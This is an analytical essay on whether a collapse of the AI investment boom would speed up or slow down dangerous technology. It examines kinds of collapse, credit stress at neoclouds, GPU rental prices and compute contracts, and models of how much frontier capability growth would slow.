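# Would the collapse of the AI investment boom speed up or slow down dangerous technology?

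## The question and the two opposing answers

An investment bubble is a period in which investors pay more for a class of assets than its income can justify, usually because they believe prices will keep rising or revenue will come sooner than it does. The bubble bursts when enough investors and lenders lose that belief at once. During the American telecoms bubble of the late 1990s, companies laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling, and several of them went bankrupt, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. Newcomers then bought the cable at bargain prices.

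Many economists and investors suspect AI is in a bubble. If investment collapsed, many chips, power connections and skilled people would become available for other work. Some people think this would speed up dangerous work in biotechnology, cyberattacks and military robotics. Others think less money would slow progress everywhere.

Here, a collapse means a large and lasting fall in investment in AI companies and their computing infrastructure. A fall in share prices alone does not count, because investment does not always follow share prices. By November 2026 the shares of the largest cloud companies had dropped 27% from their peak, according to the economist Paul Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts*. Yet Amazon was promising to invest considerably more in 2027 than the $220 billion it had planned for 2026, as the German investors' site aktiencheck.de reported in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*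 (2026).

### What the money buys

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Most of the third-quarter spending went to chips and sites for servers, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

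The chips are mainly GPUs (graphics processing units), such as Nvidia's H100, which do a very large number of calculations at once. People in the field call the chips' processing power "compute" and measure it in operations or hours of chip time. The chips sit in data centres, which need electricity. Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana would use twice as much as New Orleans, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), and American utilities expect to invest $1.4 trillion in power infrastructure between 2025 and 2030. AI companies also have to pay for data and specialised staff.

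AI companies use compute for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until it performs well. Training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Inference is running the trained model each time somebody asks it a question or sets it a task. A company that runs short of money can put off its next training run, but it can't put off inference without turning customers away.

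The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the hardware belongs to hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can pay for data centres with money from their other businesses. They have become less able to do so. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in. Neoclouds are newer companies that borrow to buy GPUs and rent them out. The two largest, CoreWeave and Nebius, planned to invest $38 billion and $27 billion in 2026.

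Last, some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, and users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Whoever ends up with cheap chips can then use them to run such models.

### The case for acceleration

The argument that a collapse would speed up dangerous technology has five steps.

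1. Investment in AI falls a long way and stays down.
2. AI companies and the clouds that serve them no longer need all their chips, power and staff.
3. With too many sellers in the market, these resources become cheap.
4. Users who could not afford them during the boom take them up.
5. Those users do more dangerous work than the AI companies would have done with the same resources.

Different writers have supplied different steps. An April 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, shows the middle ones clearly. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that people who want to restrain AI companies should prepare for a crash, because it would leave those companies weak. A commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that AI companies can cut training and research at short notice, but the worldwide build-out for inference costs much more and needs years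 of use to pay for itself. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt cloud providers and, as a side effect, their oversupply would make compute cheap. Vladimir_Nesov thought the gains and losses for AI companies might cancel out.

Remmelt accepted the point and found it worrying. Compute would stay cheap for the three years or more that the GPUs last. By then, many of the remaining researchers would have decided that enlarging transformers (the network design behind most current models) and training them on internet text was a dead end. Without investors and managers pressing for products, these researchers would follow their own curiosity, and some might invent designs that need less compute and data.

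How much weight this deserves depends on why investors pulled out. If they left because larger models had stopped improving, researchers would have good reason to look for new methods. If models were still improving but revenue had lagged behind, the surviving companies would more likely continue with the same approach on a smaller budget. Bengio and colleagues found capabilities still improving in early 2026, so the first case looks less likely than it did when Remmelt wrote. A collapse might also free up few chips or researchers. Knight Lee, another commenter in the exchange, expected companies that want an AI team to buy the ones that fail. Microsoft, for example, might absorb OpenAI. The chips and researchers would then go to the buyers rather than to new groups.

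The writer Cory Doctorow predicts nearly the same aftermath as Remmelt but welcomes it. In Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), he expects the crash to leave behind cheap GPUs from bankruptcy sales, skilled statisticians looking for work, and open models that nobody has yet bothered to make efficient. He compares this to San Francisco after the dotcom crash, with its empty offices, spare servers and idle programmers, and looks forward to things like a voice assistant for a dishwasher that runs on a chip costing a few dollars. He and Remmelt disagree mainly about what people will build with these leftovers. But Doctorow also expects the crash to damage the economy so badly that hardly anyone can afford advanced GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with his point about bankruptcy sales, since low prices help only buyers who still have money.

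The people who buy computing power after a crash may well be those who were already wealthy. Transformer raises the possibility that well-funded investors or AI companies could buy it at a steep discount and speed up their own research towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University doubts that newcomers would gain much, because three-year-old chips, even at fire-sale prices, would not let them challenge the technology giants, who can afford the latest hardware. He seems right about competition, but his point weakens the argument about danger less, because someone who wants a capability that the most advanced AI had two years ago doesn't need to beat Google.

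The argument depends most on its fifth step, which has the least evidence. *AI and Cheap Weapons* warns that AI could help people design weapons that are both cheap and highly lethal. Developers take at least part of this risk seriously. According to Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This shows that AI may be useful for dangerous work, but not that the people who pick up left-over chips would be the ones to do it, and most people who rent GPUs want them for ordinary purposes.

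Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes another way to reach the same conclusion, which doesn't depend on chips changing owners. AI companies short of private money would turn to the Pentagon, which would still pay, and move from chatbots towards autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. The Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

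### The case for slowdown

The opposing argument is shorter.

1. Frontier models get better because developers use more compute and better algorithms every year.
2. Growing investment pays for the compute, and for the people who improve the algorithms.
3. A collapse ends that growth.
4. So the frontier moves more slowly, and dangerous work that needs the newest models has to wait.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote an essay on a possible crash in AI stocks. An unnamed commenter on the essay argued for the first three steps, saying that AI is unusually sensitive to investment because developers turn extra money into extra capability quite directly. Apple, by contrast, held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a loss of outside money would not have done much harm to the iPhone.

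The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. A frontier run already costs about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. If these investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them sharply, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a "potential ceiling" on progress. They also reproduce a set of scenarios from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, in which a large drop in investment is one of the ways AI progress could stall by 2030. Even without a collapse, a few years of level spending, however large the sum, would break the trend of fivefold annual growth, which depends on spending that keeps rising steeply.

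Better algorithms would still drive progress after a collapse. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year, which contributes about as much as the growth in compute itself. This progress also takes money, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and research and development uses most of the compute that AI companies pay for. The two arguments conflict over whether a collapse would speed up this research. Remmelt expects researchers with cheap chips and no managers to find more efficient designs, while the commenter under Todd's essay expects fewer people to join the field and fewer ideas to come out of it. Both could be partly right, and nobody in either discussion offers data on which effect is larger.

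A slowdown might also reinforce itself. Polar, a commenter in the exchange with Remmelt, described a loop in which models fail to improve quickly, investors stop paying, the companies cut costs, and the models then improve even less.

Todd agreed that AI would slow a lot if investment in compute fell significantly and stayed down, but had two reservations. First, stocks can crash while investment holds up, especially since hyperscalers' revenues do not swing much with the economy. Todd added that this argument had become less convincing as companies borrowed more to pay for compute. Second, past investment has already funded a good deal of growth that has yet to arrive, so a cut today might not slow AI for a couple of years, and new advances in the meantime could bring investors back. This persuaded the commenter that a self-reinforcing slump was less likely.

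Growth in AI could slow and still be fast. A LessWrong commenter, in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that a burst bubble might leave the models of 2031 with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. The optimistic projection is 200 to 400 times the compute of today's models, so a third would still be roughly 70 to 130 times. This is one person's estimate, but it gives a reason to doubt that a collapse would bring AI to a halt.

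### Three meanings of "speed up"

The two answers conflict partly because "speeding up dangerous technology" can mean three things: the frontier reaches some capability sooner, more actors gain a capability that already exists, or applied work in one field, such as the design of viruses or armed drones, goes faster. The slowdown argument is mostly about the first meaning, and the acceleration argument is mostly about the other two.

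Suppose a frontier company plans to spend $6 billion on a training run. An hour of GPU time costs $3, so the money would buy 2 billion hours. Then investment collapses, the price falls to $1, and the company can raise only $1 billion. That buys 1 billion hours, half of what it planned, so its model is delayed. A small firm has $1 million to spend both before and after the collapse. The lower price raises what it can buy from about 330,000 hours to 1 million. If copying a capability that frontier models had two years ago takes 1 million hours, the small firm can afford it only after the collapse. The collapse has therefore slowed the frontier and let one more actor acquire the older capability.

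The numbers are invented, but they show what the result depends on. The frontier company loses ground only if its budget falls by a larger percentage than the price of compute. The small firm gains only if its budget survives the crash, and Krugman thinks a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, which could shrink that budget.

If a long collapse stopped progress at the frontier, capabilities could spread rapidly for a few years, but there would then be little new to spread. Developers commonly copy capabilities through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced capabilities quickly but cannot directly advance the best models, since it needs a stronger model to copy from.

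Applied work may follow neither pattern. A laboratory that waits months for the results of experiments on living cells gains little from cheaper chips, because the experiments limit its pace, but a group that lacks only compute could gain a great deal.

The first question is therefore what kind of collapse it would be, because that determines whether any chips, power or people are released at all. The next questions are how far the frontier would slow, what price the left-over chips and power would fetch, and who would get them and the people who used to work with them. Those answers are needed to judge biotechnology, cyberattack and military robotics one at a time, and to work out what would happen to safety work and regulation in the meantime.

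## Identifying what kind of collapse it is

Investment in AI could collapse for four main reasons, and each would leave different things behind.

### Four kinds of collapse

In a credit collapse, lenders refuse to finance new data centres, or charge more interest than a data centre can earn, while customers still want all the compute they can get. Builders cancel chip orders and abandon half-finished sites, and some go bankrupt. Customers still rent the working chips, so a bankruptcy mostly changes who receives the payments. It also frees unfinished buildings, promised grid connections and the bankrupt company's staff. Rental prices may even rise, because less new compute is being built.

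In a demand collapse, businesses and consumers spend much less on AI than the AI companies had counted on, so these companies need fewer chips for inference and can't afford as many for training. Chip owners then have to accept any rent above operating costs, because they would do better to switch the chips off only if rent fell below that. The argument that a collapse would speed up dangerous technology depends on a collapse of roughly this kind.

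A stall is a collapse that begins when models stop improving even though developers keep enlarging their training runs. Developers would then cut those runs and lay off many of the researchers behind them, while the public might use existing models as much as before. Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. If other developers are similar, a stall could free more than half of their chips. Some of those chips would immediately be used to serve customers, since Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it can supply.

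The fourth kind is a building halt, in which a government refuses permits, a grid operator can't connect new sites, or a war cuts off chip factories. Investment falls because there is little to spend it on, and existing chips become more valuable. Small versions are common. The developer Edged Compute will not open its Chicago site until 2028 because of delays in power transmission, according to *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026). CNA reported that Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expects companies will never build 5–10% of their planned projects. A building halt leaves chips idle only if the government also restricts the use of AI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, has warned that extreme restrictions could weaken demand.

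These kinds of collapse can be hard to tell apart. AI companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so if investors stop investing, the companies will rent fewer chips even if no user has cancelled a subscription. To the owner of the chips, a credit collapse that reaches the AI companies would look just like a demand collapse.

### The credit trouble of autumn 2026

Lenders became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026, mostly about the neocloud CoreWeave. They had been relaxed a few months earlier. In June the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion for a CoreWeave data centre at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, according to Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*.

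CoreWeave also sold bonds in June, at a yield of 9.675%. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until the company repays it, so the yield rises when the price falls. CNA reported that the June bonds yielded 15% by mid-October, and KSL reported that some CoreWeave bonds yielded about 16%. KSL put the company's debt at about $50 billion, using figures from the data firm LSEG. CoreWeave's own figure for 30 June was $35.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On 4 December its 2031 bonds yielded nearly 18% at one point, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

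Part of the October fall may have had nothing to do with AI. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, point out that bad inflation figures pushed up American government bond yields on the morning of one of the worst days. But government yields had fallen back by that evening, and CoreWeave's bond yields had risen by more than five percentage points since June, so general interest rates can explain only a little of the fall.

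Investors also turned against similar companies. Shares in Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell 32% on their first day of trading, and the Australian neocloud Firmus gave up on its own listing within three days of starting to market it, according to Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*.

CoreWeave's customers behaved differently from its lenders. The company's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, although it lost $709 million, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026). Its managers decided against selling more unsecured bonds at such yields and expected customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over the next three months. Customers would be unlikely to pay so early if they doubted they would need the chips.

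Lenders were also still happy to rely on a strong tenant. In early December they agreed to lend CoreWeave $4.35 billion for six years at about three percentage points above the benchmark rate. They did not trust CoreWeave to repay its other debts, but the chips behind this loan are used under a contract with Meta, which they trusted to pay its rent. Orders for the loan exceeded $10 billion, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

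Up to October, this was a small credit collapse among the weakest borrowers. Total investment did not fall, so it was not a collapse by the definition used here. The largest cloud companies were still increasing their capital investment, and AI-related borrowing had passed $500 billion for the year by early December, according to *CoreWeave Anleihen*.

### Why the rental prices disagree

GPU rents had risen for most of the year. By late October, rents for Nvidia's older Hopper chips had risen 160% since January for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while the rent for the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, had risen 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which uses data from the price tracker Ornn. Another tracker, Silicon Data, put the H100's rent at just under $2 an hour in January and almost $3 in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*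 (2026).

The evidence became less clear in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, says an executive at a company that sells inference reported that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks. Ornn's hourly price for a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

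SpaceX cut its hourly rate for smaller customers renting Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 to $10–12, a fall of 20–35%, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* says the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract rents for the Blackwell-based B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November. For many contracts, this was the first monthly fall SemiAnalysis had seen.

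These figures are all called GPU rents, but they measure different things. Ornn's price comes from completed hourly rentals. SemiAnalysis combines operators' prices with contract prices, and separates on-demand access from commitments of months or years, according to tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. A list price is what a provider asks, and some customers pay less. Nebius also publishes a spot price for unbooked compute. That price can change every 15 minutes, and Nebius can take the machines back whenever a customer will pay more for them, according to *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026).

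The prices for a single chip, the H200, show how much this matters:

| Price for one hour of an H200 | What the customer gets | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn, late November | A rental at the price customers were paying | 6.53 |
| Nebius list price, early December | Access on demand at a fixed price | 5.40 |
| SpaceX offer, late November | Part of a large cluster, from early 2027 | about 5 |
| Nebius spot price, average of 30 days to 6 December | Spare compute that Nebius can take back at any time | 1.56 |

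The highest figure is more than four times the lowest. The Nebius spot price would be a bargain for a computing job that can stop and restart, but spot capacity would be awkward for a company that needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

Spot prices also vary widely by location. On the evening of 6 December, Nebius was renting out a B300 for $1.00 an hour in Britain and $17.10 in another European region, against a list price of $9.50. A low spot price may therefore mean only that one provider has some idle machines in one building.

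Even the direction of GPU rental prices depends on the series. At Nebius, the spot price of the B300 held steady in early December while that of the B200 fell. In a different series, the B200 rose 4.7% and the B300 fell 5.7% in the last week of November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). None of the short-term prices covers most of the market, because companies rent most compute under private long-term contracts whose prices do not move with the spot market.

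The November price falls may not reflect a collapse in demand. Prices had dipped before. Ornn's B200 price fell 31% in three weeks in June, from $6.11 to $4.22, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026), but by late October it was far above its January level. The November falls may instead come from extra supply. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and SpaceX has more chips arriving in 2027, so it has reason to rent out its older ones quickly.

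Finally, the falls were uneven. Musk said rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, where fast networking matters less, and rising significantly for large, well-connected blocks. He sells large blocks, so he has an interest in saying this. But in the same exchange he asked other providers to rent GB300s to SpaceX for its own chatbot, which suggests there was still demand.

The most worrying evidence is OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, and had not grown since the end of the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Much of the shortfall came from a slow start for its latest model, GPT-6.2. Some customers may have switched to competitors, in which case total demand may not have fallen. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter,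 to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that was before OpenAI's growth stopped, so it doesn't show whether total demand has held up since. If both companies reported flat revenue for the fourth quarter, a demand collapse would become much more likely.

### Contracts that keep chips in use

A company in trouble may go on using its chips because it has to pay for them anyway. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports, from a confidential draft of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of this spending or must pay it however little compute it uses. That share comes to $413.7 billion, made up of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with the chip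 company Broadcom.

Under its contract with Amazon, for example, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Leaving the chips idle would save Anthropic nothing, so it would probably use them, if only for research.

The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, the S-1 registration statement it filed in October, does not show the total of its computing commitments. MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion, but that figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The $413.7 billion figure is a better starting point for estimating how much compute the contracts tie up.

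These contracts have weaknesses. A tenant may be able to sublet, and at the November trading event some AI companies were trying to pass on compute they had already leased. A tenant may also go bankrupt. American bankruptcy law lets a company abandon many of its contracts with a court's permission, and the other side can then only claim damages.

The third weakness is that some contracts are short. Anthropic's agreements with xAI, now part of SpaceX, were worth up to $84.5 billion according to the draft prospectus, but Anthropic can cancel most of this with 90 days' notice. It has reportedly decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is looking for new tenants. This is the clearest case so far of a large block of chips becoming available. But Anthropic has far more compute on order and the H200 is an older chip, so the company may just be replacing old hardware.

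Nvidia has given CoreWeave a different sort of protection. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia until April 2032 to buy any covered capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. If a few customers left, Nvidia would pay for the idle chips and could use them for its own research. It would have little reason to rent them out cheaply, because low rents would discourage other companies from buying new Nvidia chips.

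The agreement would help much less in a demand collapse, because Nvidia would have to pay for the most unsold compute just when its own sales were falling. Nvidia supports other companies in the industry in similar ways, and some investors speak of a "Bank of Nvidia", according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Nvidia would be least able to provide this support when most of those companies needed it.

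### Who would fail first

Neoclouds with large debts and few customers would probably fail first. CoreWeave's interest payments exceed its operating profit, and it depends on contracts with OpenAI worth about $22 billion. Developers with unfinished sites are in a similar position, because they have debts but no rent coming in. Lenders already prefer projects that are close to completion, according to a credit strategist quoted by KSL. But neoclouds have other ways to raise money. CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes (bonds that holders can exchange for shares) in September, and it could issue new shares, though that would make its existing ones worth less.

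Bond yields on 1 December roughly show how risky investors thought it was to lend to each company. CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yielded 16.2%, a longer bond from Oracle, the software and cloud company, yielded 8.7%, and Amazon's 2031 bonds yielded 5.5%. Investors thought CoreWeave might well fail to repay, had some doubts about Oracle, and trusted Amazon almost as much as they would a government.

The leading AI companies have enough money to last a good while. OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, and thezvi puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. But Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the chips have arrived, according to Tom's Hardware. Its funds alone would cover about fifteen months of those payments. Revenue at the third-quarter pace would add $67 billion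 a year, but that also has to cover staff and other costs. Anthropic could therefore survive a bad year, but its plans depend on growth.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would last longest because they have other businesses, and they might buy the failed companies' assets. But they could not keep building at the present rate without lenders. The bank J.P. Morgan expects the hyperscalers, including Oracle, to invest about $5.5 trillion in AI by 2030 and to fund only about a quarter of it from their own cash flow and new shares, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

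The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceeded $4 trillion. The Bank added that these commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell. Disappointing sales at the AI companies could therefore cause credit problems for the companies best able to carry on.

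### Telling the four apart

No single number separates the four kinds, but rents, lending and the behaviour of customers should together do so.

| Kind of collapse | GPU rents | Lending | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit collapse | Steady or rising | Weak borrowers pay far more than strong ones, or get nothing | Customers pay in advance; builders leave sites unfinished |
| Demand collapse | Falling for most chips and contract lengths | Even a contract with a good tenant no longer reassures lenders | AI companies' revenue falls; tenants sublet or leave |
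| Stall | Falling most for large, well-connected clusters | Lenders still finance inference but avoid training sites | Larger training runs bring no better models; use of existing models holds up |
| Building halt | Rising | Owners of finished sites borrow easily | Officials refuse permits; grid connections or chips arrive late |

In early December 2026, most of the evidence still fits a credit collapse limited to weak borrowers, though there are first hints of a problem among customers. A stall looks unlikely because the Bank of England found that frontier capabilities had continued to grow since July and, if Musk is right, large clusters are becoming more expensive. The strongest sign that the collapse was getting worse would be a lasting fall in long-contract rents for large clusters, together with falling revenue at several AI companies.

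A fall in share prices is not necessarily a fall in demand, though people often treat it as one. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, and these can shrink because interest rates rise or competitors cut their prices, even while customers use more compute than ever. Companies listed on the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November and then recovered part of it, but the number of people using AI does not change that fast. The difference is even clearer at Nebius. Its shares have lost almost two-thirds of their value since June, yet it raised its list prices in October, during that fall.

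## Estimating how far frontier AI would slow, and whether it would catch up

How much a collapse would slow frontier AI depends on how closely progress follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models capability growth as proportional to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, capability does too.

They measure capability by the "time horizon", a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, pays skilled people to do most of them, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve of how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon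 refers to tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### Capability in proportion to compute

The model works in four steps.

1. A model's time horizon Y depends on the compute used to train it, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how much developers get out of each unit of compute: Y = F(A × C).
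2. Developers raise efficiency by running experiments, which use compute E. The rate of improvement, dA/dt, is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means good ideas run out sooner.
3. If E grows steadily, efficiency settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At recent rates of growth this takes only months.
4. If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then the growth rate of Y = c × the growth rate of (E + C), where c = γ × (1 + λ/β). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.

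Whitfill and colleagues infer that c is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which makes c about 0.89.

They tested one part of this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within a family differ in size but share their training methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. If γ is constant, a graph of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, they found that a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation. The figure rose to 95% after a correction for the Llama models, which were all trained on the same amount of text.

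The evidence covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. The line also flattened slightly at the top. If this is real, each further gain takes more compute, and a slowdown causes a longer delay. The researchers found that models would reach a one-week horizon seven years late if the curve flattens, compared with two years late if it stays straight.

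The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, under which its compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than under the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because models are further from that level, so more of the remaining progress has to happen in the slow years. OpenAI made these plans as a growing company, and a collapse would cut compute growth sooner and by more than they assume.

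Suppose a developer's compute has been growing 3.55-fold a year, and after a collapse it grows only 1.4-fold a year because spending stays flat and all the growth comes from better chips. Because growth compounds, the two rates are compared by their logarithms, which gives ln 1.4 / ln 3.55 = 0.336 / 1.267 = 0.27. Capability would grow at 27% of its earlier rate, and a doubling that used to take seven months would take about 26.

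Recent models have improved faster than that. METR's fit in October 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same slowdown would lengthen that to about 16 months, or 13 to 20 months across the interval. In April 2026, METR measured a horizon of about 17 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 17 hours to a month of work, about 167 hours, takes a little over three doublings. That would take 14 months at the recent pace and more than four years after the slowdown.

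The 17-hour figure is uncertain, since METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The doubling time is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

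The faster doubling is hard to reconcile with the model, in which capability growth can speed up for long only if compute growth does. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar change in a separate index of test scores, which has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The change came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeds.

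*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Until then, developers can expand reinforcement learning quickly by moving compute from other kinds of training. If that is right, a collapse in 2027 would slow progress more than one in 2025 would have, because developers could no longer make up for a smaller budget by moving compute.

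### What a sudden cut would do

The proportional formula applies to slower growth in compute but fails when compute shrinks. If a developer lost half its chips, the formula would predict that its models would get worse, even though the developer would still have the best model it had trained.

The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, can handle a sudden cut in compute if capability is treated as a stock. The stock is all the training a developer has done so far, with each unit of compute weighted by how good the training methods were at the time. A cut slows the stock's growth without shrinking it.

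One estimate made this way is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. It compares two imaginary companies that have just reached the same level of capability:

- One keeps all its compute and staff but never gets any more.
- The other loses nine-tenths of its compute, spread evenly over experiments, AI systems that do research and final training runs, and then stays at that level.

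The second company takes about six times as long as the first to reach the next milestone. But a company that suffered such a cut after the boom would fall behind its old trend by more than a factor of six, because during the boom a company's compute grows several-fold a year.

Just after the cut, progress drops to a tenth of its former rate, because the company trains with a tenth of the compute. It then partly recovers. The company goes on finding better methods, though more slowly, and these make each remaining chip count for more. In the long run the slowdown is

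N = (m × 10^d)^(1/(1+d))

where m is how many times slower the search for better methods becomes at first, and d is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If m is 3.2 and d is 1, for example, N is about 5.7. If improvements get harder very quickly, N approaches 10, since better methods can't make up for any of the lost compute. If they hardly get harder at all, N is simply m.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving today. The estimate of how much experiments matter is also uncertain, because it relies on a poll of AI researchers. The calculation treats training as one continuous run, but a real company sometimes has to start a new model from scratch. That would take far longer with a tenth of the chips, so the estimate of six may be too low.

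Most frontier companies would face a cut much smaller than tenfold unless they went bankrupt, because they have long-term compute contracts. If the relation behind the estimate also holds for smaller cuts, a company that lost half its research compute would progress about 1.7 times more slowly than one that kept it all.

The timing of the cut slightly affects how much progress slows, but it matters much more for the length of the delay. If the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, progress would be about five times slower instead of six, probably because people still do more of the research at that stage and they keep working when the chips are gone. If a company with frozen compute were three years from a dangerous capability, a sixfold slowdown would turn that into 18 years. If it were six months away, the same slowdown would turn that into three years. Once a company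 has finished training the dangerous model, a cut can't delay that model.

### If AI does the research

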